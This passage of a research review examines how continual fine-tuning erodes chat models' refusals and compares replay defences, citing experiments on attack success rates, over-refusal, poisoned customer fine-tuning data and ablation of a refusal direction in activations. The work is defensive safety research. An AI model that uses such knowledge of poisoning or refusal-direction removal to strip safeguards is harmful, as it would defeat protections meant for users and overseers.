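One possible explanation is that the first task moved the model close to the edge of the safety basin, and the science questions then pushed it out. If so, code and German should also have done more harm when they came later, but on Llama they mostly did not. The short-answer examples that Bach and colleagues found so damaging don't explain the pattern either. Answers to the science questions do begin with a single letter, but the same questions did the least harm when Llama was trained on them first.

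Another possible explanation is that ASR counts only harmful answers, so it can miss a loss of refusal. A model that fails to refuse may still produce nothing harmful, such as a fragment of code or a few words of German. Training on code or German news might weaken Llama's refusal and also make it worse at answering English requests. Training on science questions would then restore its ability to answer in English but not its refusal, and ASR would jump.

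Two findings fit this account. When code came last, Llama's ASR was as low as 19.6%, but the model had not gone back to refusing often. Judging from the reported average and spread, it refused at most about 13% of the hard OR-Bench prompts in that sequence. In the original TRACE experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning scores rose after training on the science questions and fell after the other tasks, probably because the science answers include explanations. The account remains a guess, and it fits Mistral less well because science questions raised Mistral's ASR considerably even when they came first. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado published the models' responses, so other researchers could check the account by reading what the models wrote after the code stage.

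### A steadier decline in SafeAnchor

A second set of unprotected runs shows a larger and more regular loss. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose a method that restricts weight updates and compare it with ordinary LoRA training on medical questions, legal tasks and code. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with five seeds and scored each model's safety out of 100, where higher is safer. With ordinary training, the score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the medical stage, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after code. In a longer run, it fell to 32.7 after finance and 24.9 after science.

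The losses at successive stages were 13.1, 16.8, 17.9, 10.9 and 7.8 points. They grew over the first three stages, whereas in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs the first stage caused the largest loss. The order of the domains made little difference. Across all six orders of the first three domains, the final score stayed between 40.5 and 44.9 and varied no more between orders than between seeds. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 in the one order tested.

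These numbers are hard to reconcile with the way the paper defines its score. The safety score is supposed to be the average of three parts:

safety = (H + T + (100 − B))/3,

where H is the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests refused, T is the score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model gives truthful answers, and B is a measure of social bias from a benchmark called BBQ. An average of 91.4 means that the three parts add up to 274.2. Even if the model refused every harmful request and showed no bias, T would have to be at least 74.2.

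Published results for this model are far lower. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024) gives Llama-2-7B-Chat 0.45, or 45 out of 100, on MC2, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. With that value, the highest possible safety score is (100 + 45 + 100)/3, or 81.7. The comparison is not conclusive, because researchers score TruthfulQA in several ways. *TruthFlow* (2025), for example, uses two multiple-choice scores, ratings by GPT-4 and an automatic comparison with reference answers. Guo and colleagues don't specify which method they used, and ratings of open answers could be higher than MC2 scores.

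The score of 24.9 at the bottom of the scale is just as puzzling. It means that the three parts add up to 74.7. Guo and colleagues put the floor for refusals at about 20%, and *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* gives the pretrained Llama-2-7B, before any chat training, 39 on MC2. With those two values, B would have to be about 84 out of 100, which would mean that harmless training on exam questions, contracts, code and finance had made the model extremely biased.

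A simpler possibility is that the reported figure is a refusal rate. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues use 91.4 as the original model's refusal rate when they calculate the refusal rate at which their method should intervene. If so, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse rose from 8.6% to 56.4% in three stages. This rise is close to the worst that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw on Llama-3-8B.

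Neither reading fits Mistral's score. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured a starting ASR of 52.1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, so it refused at most 47.9% of the requests. A composite of 88.7 would require refusing at least 66.1%, even with perfect scores on truthfulness and bias. Guo and colleagues may have used another version, other prompts or a more lenient judge. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the SafeAnchor runs are reasonable evidence that safety keeps falling beyond three stages, but weak evidence of how far or how fast it falls.

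### Why the two studies disagree about order

The two studies used almost the same training settings. Both used 5,000 examples per task, three epochs, rank-16 LoRA on the same four attention matrices, and a peak learning rate of 0.0002. The explanation must therefore lie mostly in the measures, the models or the tasks.

Averaging three benchmarks could hide an order effect that appears in only one of them, but not an effect as large as the one in Llama-3. Llama-3's final ASR differed by 32.5 points between the best and worst orders. If only the refusal part of the average moved that much, the average would still differ by nearly 11 points, but the SafeAnchor scores differ by 4.4. If the SafeAnchor score is a refusal rate instead, there is no averaging across benchmarks to hide the effect.

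The model probably matters more than the tasks. On the same tasks, the final attack success rate varied between orders by 18.3 points for Mistral and 9.6 for Gemma. No one has run Llama-2-7B-Chat through the six orders of code, German and science.

The two studies also use different kinds of tasks. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequence, the model continues raw Python files and writes summaries in German, both of which are far from an ordinary English request. The SafeAnchor tasks are closer to normal chat, with English questions about medicine and law followed by code written to instructions. Because these tasks are more alike, their order should matter less.

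The SafeAnchor results show a weak version of the same pattern, with a gap of only about three points. The two orders that ended with medical questions had the lowest safety scores, 40.5 and 41.3, while the other four ranged from 42.8 to 44.9. In both studies, the worst final task was one that trains the model to answer exam-style questions in English.

### Earlier findings on skills and safety

In 2023, in the first large study of such sequences in chat models, Wang and colleagues trained five models on all eight TRACE tasks and tested them on six general benchmarks. They concluded that the training harmed the models' skills but not their safety. After ordinary training of all its weights, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost 2.6 points on average. It lost 22.6 points in school mathematics and 10.1 in general reasoning, but gains of 9.8 in multilingual question answering and 7.3 in reading comprehension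 partly offset these losses. The 13-billion-parameter version lost 13.3 points on average, and its mathematics score fell from 43.1 to 2.1. (The paper's abstract gives the starting score as 28.8.) The models also became noticeably worse at following instructions. Safety seemed nearly unchanged for both Llama models, but only on the narrow hate-speech test described in the first section.

A year later, in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues at Meta (2024) tested directly whether models forget safety more easily than capabilities. They paired each of three capability tasks with each of three safety tasks. The capability tasks were sets of science and common-sense questions. The safety tasks were to label statements as toxic or harmless, to answer questions without relying on stereotypes, and to respond well after someone objects to an unsafe remark. For each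 of the nine pairs, they fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-2-7B on the two tasks in both orders and measured how much of the first task it forgot.

In all nine pairs, the model forgot more when the safety task came first. Safety tasks lost 17.9 points on average, while capability tasks lost 3.8. The losses varied widely. After training on the same set of common-sense questions, the model lost 46.9 points on the stereotype task but only 0.8 on the dialogue task.

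Ung and colleagues trace the difference to how sharply a task's error rises when the weights move. If θ is the weights after the first task and Δθ is the change that the second task makes, the increase in the first task's error is approximately

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ ‖Δθ‖².

H, the Hessian, describes how the error curves around θ, and ρ is the largest curvature in any direction. Doubling the curvature doubles the largest possible increase in error, and doubling the distance the weights move quadruples it. Two of the three safety tasks had much higher curvature than the capability tasks. Across all six tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though six points are few for such a fit. The formula also suggests that two equal weight changes in the same direction would quadruple the largest possible increase, because they double the distance, while two at right angles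 would only double the increase. Safety loss could therefore accelerate or grow evenly, depending on how similar the tasks' updates are.

Part of the gap between safety and capability losses comes from how far above chance the model scored before the loss. In one pair of tasks, each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The model reached 91.2% on the toxicity task and fell to 53.1% after training on the common-sense questions. In the opposite order, it reached only 61.1% on the common-sense questions and fell to 51.8% after training on the toxicity task. The losses are 38.1 and 9.3 points, but in both cases the model lost nearly all of its accuracy above chance.

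Ung and colleagues also found that forgetting within a task was uneven across demographic groups. They call this biased forgetting and define it as the loss for one group minus the average loss. On the toxicity task, the model lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims, whichever capability task followed. The largest gap was 10.1 points above an average loss of 38.1, so an average safety score can hide a considerably worse result for one group. These results do not measure refusal, because the researchers chose a model without chat training to keep refusals from interfering.

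### Safety compared with task skill

In the 2026 experiments, the models lost refusal much faster than the skills they had just learnt. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far the score on each earlier task had fallen from its best by the end of the sequence. Without replay, the average drop was at most 2.3 points, while ASR rose by 16.6 points on Mistral and 27.7 on Llama over the same stages. Points of code similarity and points of ASR are different units, but a developer who watched only the task scores would have seen almost no sign of the safety loss.

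The comparison is somewhat biased against safety, because all three stages could damage refusal, while only one or two later stages could damage the skills learned from each earlier task. Task skills are also not always this durable. LoRA training on all of TRACE gave a backward transfer of −45.7.

A fairer comparison is with other abilities that the new training data don't exercise, and it isn't clear that safety declines faster than these. In the SafeAnchor runs, the safety score fell by 47.8 points while MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. But MMLU scores tend to change little. In the TRACE experiments, the same model's MMLU score barely moved while its mathematics score collapsed. Testing whether refusal is unusually fragile would require tracking it alongside an ability as fragile as mathematics through the same sequence of tasks. The present evidence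 supports the claim that refusal fades faster than recently trained tasks, but not that it is the most fragile ability a chat model has learnt.

A safety test after one stage would have caught some of the loss in every one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences, but would have predicted the final level poorly. Llama's ASR was 10.4% after training on science questions first, so a developer might have judged the data nearly harmless, but ASR was 43.3% and 52.1% in the two sequences that ended with science. A high reading can mislead too. Mistral's ASR was 75.8% after German and science, then fell to 67.1% after the code stage, possibly without any refusals being restored. Testing each task on the original model and adding up the increases would not predict the final level either. On Llama, the three tasks raised ASR by 24.6, 22.9 and 4.6 points when each came first, which would predict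 a final ASR of 57.9% for every order, but the actual results ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. The developer has to test the model after each stage of the sequence it will actually go through, and record refusals as well as harmful answers.

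## What replay trains on

Supervised replay trains a model to give the answers stored in the replay buffer. Distillation replay trains it to keep the output scores that an earlier version of the model gave on the same examples. The two methods produce very different models even with identical buffers. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's comparison, Mistral trained with supervised replay answered almost no harmful requests, but it also refused about two-thirds of the hard OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless. Distillation replay left both rates close to those of the original model.

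### One loss, four cases

A single formula covers both methods. X and Y are the new task's examples and answers, and Xᵣ and Yᵣ are the stored examples and answers. Training minimises

L = CE(f(X), Y) + β · CE(f(Xᵣ), Yᵣ) + α · MSE(f(Xᵣ), Zᵣ).

Here f gives the model's logits, the raw scores for every possible next token before the model converts them into probabilities. Zᵣ holds the original model's logits on the stored examples. CE is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens of an answer, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of logits.

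| β | α | Method | What the replay terms pull the model towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No replay | Nothing |
| 1 | 0 | Supervised replay | The stored answers |
| 0 | 1 | Distillation replay | The original model's behaviour |
| 1 | 1 | Both | A compromise between the two |

To see how the terms differ, suppose that only the first token of an answer matters, and that "I" opens a refusal and "Sure" opens a harmful answer. Suppose also that the original model refuses a certain harmful request 40% of the time, and that the stored answer is a refusal.

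With supervised replay, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a token's logit is p − 1 for the stored token and p for any other, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the stored refusal starts with "I", and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.4 and "Sure" 0.6, training pushes the logit of "I" up and the logit of "Sure" down, each with a strength of 0.6. The push weakens as refusal becomes more likely, but it reaches zero only when the probability of refusal is 100%.

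With distillation replay, the derivative is proportional to the current logit minus the original one, so it is zero at the start, when the two models are the same. Distillation pulls the chance of refusal back towards the original model's 40%, whether the new task has lowered it to 10% or something else has raised it to 90%.

With both terms weighted equally and no new task, the total loss in this example is smallest when the model refuses about 60% of the time. In a real model, distillation has much less influence on any one token, because the squared error is averaged over the whole vocabulary. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so raising one token's logit by 5 adds only 25/32,000, or about 0.0008, to the loss. The distillation term therefore penalizes broad changes in the logits but barely penalizes a change to a few opening words. This may be why the combined method behaves more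 like supervised replay on Mistral.

The distillation term comes from image classification. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced Dark Experience Replay (DER), which stores a network's logits alongside old images and trains the network to match them. It matches logits because converting them into probabilities discards some information. The paper also proposed the combined version, DER++, which adds the correct labels to offset the bias that a sudden change in the data could leave in the stored logits. A chat model that complies with harmful requests poses a similar problem, since its logits are a poor guide to what it should do.

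### The factorial experiment

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran all four cases on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using three of the task orders described in the previous section. Their 500-example buffer came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of safety training data. It contained 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers, but no examples from the earlier tasks. They kept only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones it answered, but the supervised targets were the dataset's answers rather than the model's own. Each epoch used the whole buffer, so the model saw every stored example nine times over three stages.

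The table gives averages over the three orders at the end of training, in percent.

| Model and method | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, hard OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Distillation replay | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama, original | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
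| No replay | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Supervised replay | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Distillation replay | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

The combined method is attractive on Llama because its attack success rate (ASR) is nearly as low as supervised replay's and it causes less than half as much over-refusal on XSTest. The choice is harder on Mistral, where the combined method's ASR is 6 points higher than supervised replay's, but its over-refusal is 6 points lower on the hard prompts and 11 points lower on XSTest. Even with the combined method, the Mistral model still refuses most of the hard prompts.

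Adding 500 examples also lengthens each stage from 936 to 1,032 updates and changes how examples are grouped into batches. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado therefore ran a matched control in which the stored examples took up places in the batches but contributed nothing to the loss. In this control, ASR was 71.2% on Mistral and 41.7% on Llama, slightly higher than with ordinary training, so the extra updates can't explain the benefit of replay.

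They also tested whether the effects of the two terms add up. The interaction is the effect of supervised replay when distillation is present, minus its effect when distillation is absent. For ASR on Mistral, this is

(7.1 − 46.7) − (1.0 − 69.6) = −39.6 + 68.6 = +29.0 points.

Supervised replay lowered ASR by 68.6 points on its own but by only 39.6 points when added to distillation. On Llama, the interaction was +33.6 points. With the matched control as the baseline instead of ordinary training, the interactions were +30.6 and +37.0 points.

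These large interactions are weak evidence of how the two terms work together, because ASR cannot fall below zero. If the effects had added up, the combined ASR on Mistral would have been 46.7 − 68.6 = −21.9%. Even an ASR of 0% would have produced an interaction of +21.9 on Mistral and +32.2 on Llama.

Over-refusal on XSTest is more informative, since it was well away from both 0% and 100%. Supervised replay raised over-refusal by 25.2 points on Mistral and 21.4 on Llama without distillation, and by 9.4 and 6.0 points with it. Distillation therefore limits the needless refusals that supervised replay causes, at least on these prompts.

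The protection also held up well across task orders. With the combined loss, final ASR over all six orders ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama. Without replay, it varied by 18 points on Mistral and 32 on Llama. The contrast between the methods was the same across three random seeds in one order, and in a single order on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma, supervised replay ended with an ASR of 1.2% and refused 91.6% of the hard prompts, while distillation ended with an ASR of 2.1% and refused 82.4%. The original Gemma had an ASR of 2.1% and refused 79.0%.

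Task scores again barely reflected this. Mistral's average final score on code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever loss was used. Average forgetting of earlier tasks was at most 1.2 points with replay, about half the maximum without it.

### Why distillation keeps the original model's faults

Distillation replay prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning but corrected little that was wrong beforehand. Mistral still gave nearly as many harmful answers as before any fine-tuning. Llama had the opposite fault of needlessly refusing the hard OR-Bench prompts. Distillation preserved that too, although ordinary fine-tuning would have removed most of it.

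Mistral did not learn these harmful answers from the buffer, which contained only harmful requests that the original model had refused. The answers persisted because nothing in the loss penalized them. The distillation loss is already zero for the original model, so that term does not train it to refuse anything new.

Supervised replay had a much larger effect on the same prompts. The dataset's refusals use different wording from the model's own, and training keeps raising their probability even when the model already refuses. The model then starts refusing requests outside the buffer too, including harmful ones that Mistral used to answer and harmless ones that look dangerous. Whether this is an improvement depends on the starting model and on how much the developer minds each kind of error.

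### The mix of examples in the buffer

Adjusting the share of harmless examples is another way to limit over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated two of the Mistral sequences with 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples, using the combined loss.

| Order of tasks and buffer | ASR | XSTest | Hard OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, German, code; 70% harmful | 8.3 | 17.6 | 58.8 |
| Science, German, code; 50% harmful | 13.8 | 16.0 | 48.0 |
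| German, code, science; 70% harmful | 6.7 | 17.6 | 64.6 |
| German, code, science; 50% harmful | 7.9 | 16.8 | 50.0 |

The balanced buffer reduced refusals of the hard prompts by 11 to 15 points and raised ASR by 1 to 6 points. Over-refusal on XSTest hardly changed, and the model still refused the hard prompts nearly four times as often as the original Mistral. The experiment used only one seed and two orders, so the results show the direction of the trade-off but not the best ratio.

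The kind of harmless example may matter more than the number. The harmful requests in the buffer were plainly worded, while the harmless ones came from WildJailbreak's "adversarial" category, which contains harmless requests written in the elaborate style of a jailbreak. The model could therefore have fitted the buffer by refusing plain requests on sensitive subjects and answering elaborate ones. XSTest and OR-Bench mostly consist of plain requests on sensitive subjects, so this rule would produce many needless refusals. Replacing the elaborate harmless requests with plainly worded ones, which WildJailbreak also includes, while keeping the ratio fixed would test this explanation.

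### What happens to the refusal direction

Earlier work, described in the section on harmless training data, had found a direction in a model's activations that controls much of its refusal. It would be convenient if a developer could monitor safety by checking that fine-tuning had left this direction alone. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extracted the direction again after each stage and compared it with the original using cosine similarity,

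cos(r, r₀) = (r · r₀) / (‖r‖ ‖r₀‖),

which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

They also removed each model's own direction from its activations while it responded to 60 harmful requests, and measured the fraction of refusals that disappeared. This fraction is 1 − R′/R, where R is the share of requests the model normally refuses and R′ is the share it refuses after the removal. The table gives averages over three task orders at the end of training.

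| Method | Mistral, cosine | Mistral, refusals lost | Llama, cosine | Llama, refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 42% | 1.000 | 69% |
| No replay | 0.737 | −29% | 0.891 | 65% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 19% | 0.827 | 6% |
| Distillation replay | 0.976 | 32% | 0.995 | 71% |
| Both | 0.960 | 30% | 0.992 | 54% |

Distillation kept the direction almost intact. On Mistral, the cosine was 0.976, a rotation of about 13 degrees. Supervised replay did not restore the direction. The cosine was 0.718, a rotation of 44 degrees, which is slightly more than with no replay. Yet ASR was 1.0% with supervised replay, 46.7% with distillation and 69.6% with no replay.

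These results rule out similarity to the original direction as a measure of safety. The direction rotated a lot in both the safest and the least safe Mistral models. A model can also have a low ASR without preserving the direction, and preserving it was not enough for a low ASR on Mistral, where the original direction never prevented much harmful compliance.

Removing the direction eliminated 69% of the original Llama's refusals but only 6% of its refusals after supervised replay, and the result was the same with three seeds. The new direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but the model no longer depended on it to refuse. Refusal may have moved to another direction or layer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a single layer in each model, so they could not tell which, and the result doesn't show that refusal had become harder to remove in general.

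The negative figure for Mistral without replay reflects only two or three more refusals. The model initially refused about 15% of the 60 requests, so this increase was a rise of 29%.

### Distillation from a safer model

Distillation looks much better when the model it preserves is already safe. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied the setting where a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. They first safety-trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests from WildJailbreak. They then fine-tuned it once with LoRA, on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or Python code. For distillation replay, they stored harmful requests, refusals and the safety-trained model's logits. The buffer was 5% of the size of the customer's data, with 250 examples for the first two tasks and 500 for code.

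The experiments also included poisoned data, in which 10% of the customer's examples paired dangerous requests with harmful answers. The table gives ASR, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. SafeInstr is an earlier form of supervised replay that mixes safety examples into the training data.

| Customer data and method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no protection | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
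| Harmless, distillation replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Poisoned, no protection | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Poisoned, SafeInstr | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Poisoned, distillation replay | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

On harmless data, the protection lowered accuracy by 2.8 points in mathematics, 1.0 on film reviews and 1.8 in code. Alssum and colleagues also raised the poisoned share of the mathematics data to 30%, or 1,500 harmful examples, which is six times the number of examples in the buffer. ASR with distillation replay was still only 4.8%, compared with 84.8% without protection.

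Distillation did at least as well as supervised replay in these tests, but it left far more harmful compliance in the factorial experiment. The starting models probably explain most of this difference. Alssum and colleagues distilled from a model that had just learnt to refuse WildJailbreak's harmful requests, and their buffer came from the same safety data. On such examples the teacher assigns high probability to the stored refusal, so matching its logits has nearly the same effect as training on the stored answer. The teacher in the factorial experiment, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was much less safe.

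The models with distillation replay still showed some over-refusal. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, they refused 14.4% (mathematics), 8.9% (film reviews) and 16.1% (code) of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with about 1% for the unprotected models. These figures average XSTest and two OR-Bench sets, so they aren't comparable with the hard OR-Bench figures above. The comparison also leaves out the safety-trained model before the customer's fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many of the refusals distillation added and how many it preserved.

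Learning without Forgetting shows why the choice of stored prompts matters. Like distillation replay, it keeps the model close to its safety-trained version, but it uses the customer's examples and needs no buffer. With 10% poisoned data, its ASR on mathematics was 2.7%, about the same as with distillation replay, and it caused fewer needless refusals. At 20%, its ASR rose to 55.6%, while distillation replay stayed at 3.5%. The favourable figures at 10% need checking, because the paper gives Learning without Forgetting identical ASRs on harmless and poisoned data for all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%). One set may have been copied from the other by mistake.

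The experiments cover one round of fine-tuning, so they don't show whether this protection lasts through several rounds. The factorial experiment suggests it might, since distillation kept both models near their starting points for three stages.

### Replay data that the model writes itself

A developer without a model's original safety data can ask the model to write replacements. Training on a model's own answers is closely related to distillation, even though the loss looks like that of supervised replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, give the derivation. If π is the frozen original model and θ the model in training, the divergence between them is

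KL(π ‖ θ) = E[ln π(x)] − E[ln θ(x)],

where both averages are over texts x that the original model generates. The first term doesn't depend on θ, so training can only change the second. That term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the original model's own text. Minimising one therefore minimises the other.

In the earlier example, the original model would write a refusal 40% of the time and a harmful answer 60% of the time. A single sample gives a noisier signal than matching the probabilities, because training on it treats one token as the only right answer. But training on many such samples would also move the model towards 40% refusals. Self-written data should therefore carry over the original model's faults, unless someone edits the answers.

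In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) tested this kind of editing. They had each model write safety-related requests and then answer them. A separate moderation model flagged fewer than 10% of the answers as unsafe, and the researchers either removed those examples or replaced the answers with refusals. They mixed the resulting data into five separate fine-tuning tasks at a replay share of 10%. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers afterwards.

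| Replay data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| Own answers, unedited | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| Own answers, unsafe ones removed | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| Own answers, unsafe ones rewritten | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Aegis (public safety data) | 3.62 | 2.53 |
| BeaverTails (public safety data) | 31.60 | 14.01 |
| Model's original safety data | – | 0.60 |

Llama's own unedited answers barely helped it, and removing the unsafe ones helped only a little. Rewriting the unsafe ones nearly eliminated harmful answers. For OLMo 2, which was already safer, the editing made almost no difference, and the self-written data worked as well as the developers' original safety data. Both results fit the view that a model's own answers preserve its existing level of safety, and that improving it requires better answers from elsewhere.

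Fang and colleagues also oversampled the rewritten examples. These difficult cases made up less than a tenth of the generated data but up to half of the replay examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from concentrating on requests the model used to get wrong.

The paper gives too little attention to two of replay's drawbacks. Its main results don't include an over-refusal rate, even though training on extra refusals caused many needless refusals in the factorial experiment. On Mistral, accuracy was also lower after fine-tuning with replay than without it, at 73.1% rather than 82.4% on a pronoun test and 52.7% rather than 56.9% on medical questions.

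Replaying BeaverTails made Llama five times as harmful as it was with no replay, which Fang and colleagues attribute to low-quality or noisy examples. Alssum and colleagues had used the dangerous part of the same dataset as their poisoning data. A dataset built for safety research may contain harmful answers as well as safe ones, so a developer has to check the answers before replaying them.

Replaying outside text can also make a model forget more general knowledge, depending on the training loss. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They replayed either text that the model had generated without a prompt or pretraining text from another developer's model. Distillation, which trains the model to match the original model's probabilities, almost eliminated forgetting with either source. Ordinary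 next-token training on the outside text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn an unfamiliar body of text as well as Verilog. Distillation uses the text only to compare the two models' predictions, so the text need not contain the right answers.

Replay is also limited in small models that have trained for a very long time. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which left it little room for new information. When they fine-tuned this model on Spanish, protecting its English reduced how much Spanish it learned. A model of the same size with much less pretraining improved its Spanish with little loss of English.

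### Can general data stand in for safety data?

General instructions are easier to collect than good safety examples, and replaying them can preserve much of a model's behaviour. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on facts from engineering documents and recent biomedical articles. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on five general tests by an average of 28.1 points. Much of the drop came from a change of style. The training answers were short, and the median answer on a test of instruction following shrank from 190 words to 20, so a model might answer a request for a letter with a single sentence.

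To reduce forgetting, each original model first answered 9,600 general instructions, split evenly among instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. During fine-tuning, half the examples in every update came from these instructions and answers, and the model was trained to match the original's next-token probabilities on them. Average forgetting fell to 2.4 points. The models learned the new facts as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, gaining 15.5 points on questions about them compared with 15.2.

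Controlled variants show which part of the method matters. The forgetting figures are averages over three models and two subjects.

| What the model replays | What it trains to match | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 28.1 |
| Answers from the new task | Original model's probabilities | 20.6 |
| Own text, written without a prompt | Original model's probabilities | 9.2 |
| Dataset's answers to general instructions | The answers | 7.5 |
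| Own answers to general instructions | The answers | 3.1 |
| Own answers to general instructions | Original model's probabilities | 2.4 |

Who wrote the answers mattered more than the loss function. With the same instructions and ordinary cross-entropy, replacing the dataset's answers with the model's own reduced forgetting from 7.5 to 3.1 points. Switching from the saved answers to full probabilities then reduced it only to 2.4, as the derivation above would suggest. The prompts also mattered, since unprompted text was much less effective than answers to instructions, even with the same number of tokens. The comparison with answers from the new task is less fair, because those answers are short and supplied only about a tenth as many tokens to match.

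Shi and colleagues did not test safety, and they list it among the abilities to which their results may not extend. In their analysis, the replay loss for a small change δ in the weights is approximately ½ δᵀHδ. This is the same form as the estimate of forgetting in the previous section, but here H depends only on the replayed examples. If a change in the weights does not affect the answers to general instructions, δᵀHδ is close to zero and replay does not prevent the change, even if it also removes refusals. Ordinary instructions about translation or code seldom call for a refusal, so replaying them may not prevent such changes.

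The evidence is mixed on whether replay can protect behaviour that isn't in the buffer. General replay keeps a model's answers close to its old style, which may help because large updates towards short or unfamiliar answers are one suspected cause of safety erosion. Replaying unprompted text also reduced the loss in instruction following from 45 points to 14. But in the TRACE experiments, replaying the eight training tasks preserved performance on those tasks while the model's score in school mathematics collapsed. Learning without Forgetting also failed at high levels of poisoning when it had no safety prompts.

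General data therefore seems more likely to supplement safety examples than to replace them. Testing this would require little new training, since researchers could run the models from *InstructReplay* on the requests in HarmBench, XSTest and OR-Bench. Because the method is a form of distillation, even complete success would probably only restore each model to about the level of safety it had before fine-tuning.

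## How much to replay, and when

The simplest approach is to replay a fixed share, however much the model has forgotten. Shihab and colleagues tried two fixed shares on Llama-3-8B, drawing the replayed examples at random from the earlier tasks. The figures are averages over five task sequences and three seeds.

| Replay share | Safety score | Final forgetting | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
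| None | 54.7 | 32.6 | 72.4 |
| 10% | 70.2 | 20.0 | 69.8 |
| 30% | 75.4 | 15.9 | 67.0 |

Increasing replay from zero to 10% raised the safety score by 15.5 points and lowered new-task accuracy by 2.6 points. Increasing it from 10% to 30% raised safety by only 5.2 more points and lowered accuracy by another 2.8. Safety therefore rose by about 6 points per point of accuracy lost in the first step, and by less than 2 in the second.

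The share sets how much weight the old data have against the new. With a replay share r, training minimises (1 − r)L_new + rL_old, where L_new and L_old are the average losses on new and old data. Dividing by 1 − r gives

L_new + (r/(1 − r)) L_old.

A share of 10% therefore gives the old data a weight of 0.11, and 30% gives them 0.43. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the weight the old data would have if every token counted equally. One of the paper's models, from NVIDIA, had seen about 20 trillion tokens in pretraining and then learned from about 5 billion new ones. Counting every token equally would give the old text a weight of about 4,000, or a replay share of 99.98%. At any practical share, the model will forget some of the old data as it learns the new.

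Models trained with replay learn the new material less well partly because replayed examples take the place of new ones. When Thede and colleagues continued training with fixed replay until the models stopped improving, the models learned the new material better but needed up to 2.27 times as much training.

### What a fixed share protects

The amount of safety data replayed depends on the mix of earlier tasks as well as the replay share. In one of Shihab and colleagues' sequences, the model learns safety first, then code, creative writing and mathematics. Random replay draws equally from all earlier tasks, so safety examples make up only a third of the replay by the mathematics stage. At a 10% share, that is about one example in each batch of 32. On this sequence, raising the share from 10% to 30% increased refusals of harmful prompts from 58.7% to 67.3%, but reduced compliance with harmless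 prompts from 89.1% to 86.4%.

The other four sequences contain no safety task, which makes the average safety scores hard to explain. If replay had helped only in the safety-first sequence, that sequence's score would have had to rise by 77.5 points to raise the average by 15.5. Either replaying ordinary tasks preserved much of the models' tendency to refuse, or the other buffers held safety examples missing from the task lists. The first explanation would be evidence that general data can partly replace safety data.

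The score is the refusal rate minus a penalty for over-refusal, so it cannot be higher than the refusal rate. Yet in the safety-first sequence, the method Shihab and colleagues propose scores 85.3 while refusing only 81.2% of harmful prompts. The two figures may come from different sets of prompts. The scores can still be used to compare methods within the paper, but not as refusal rates.

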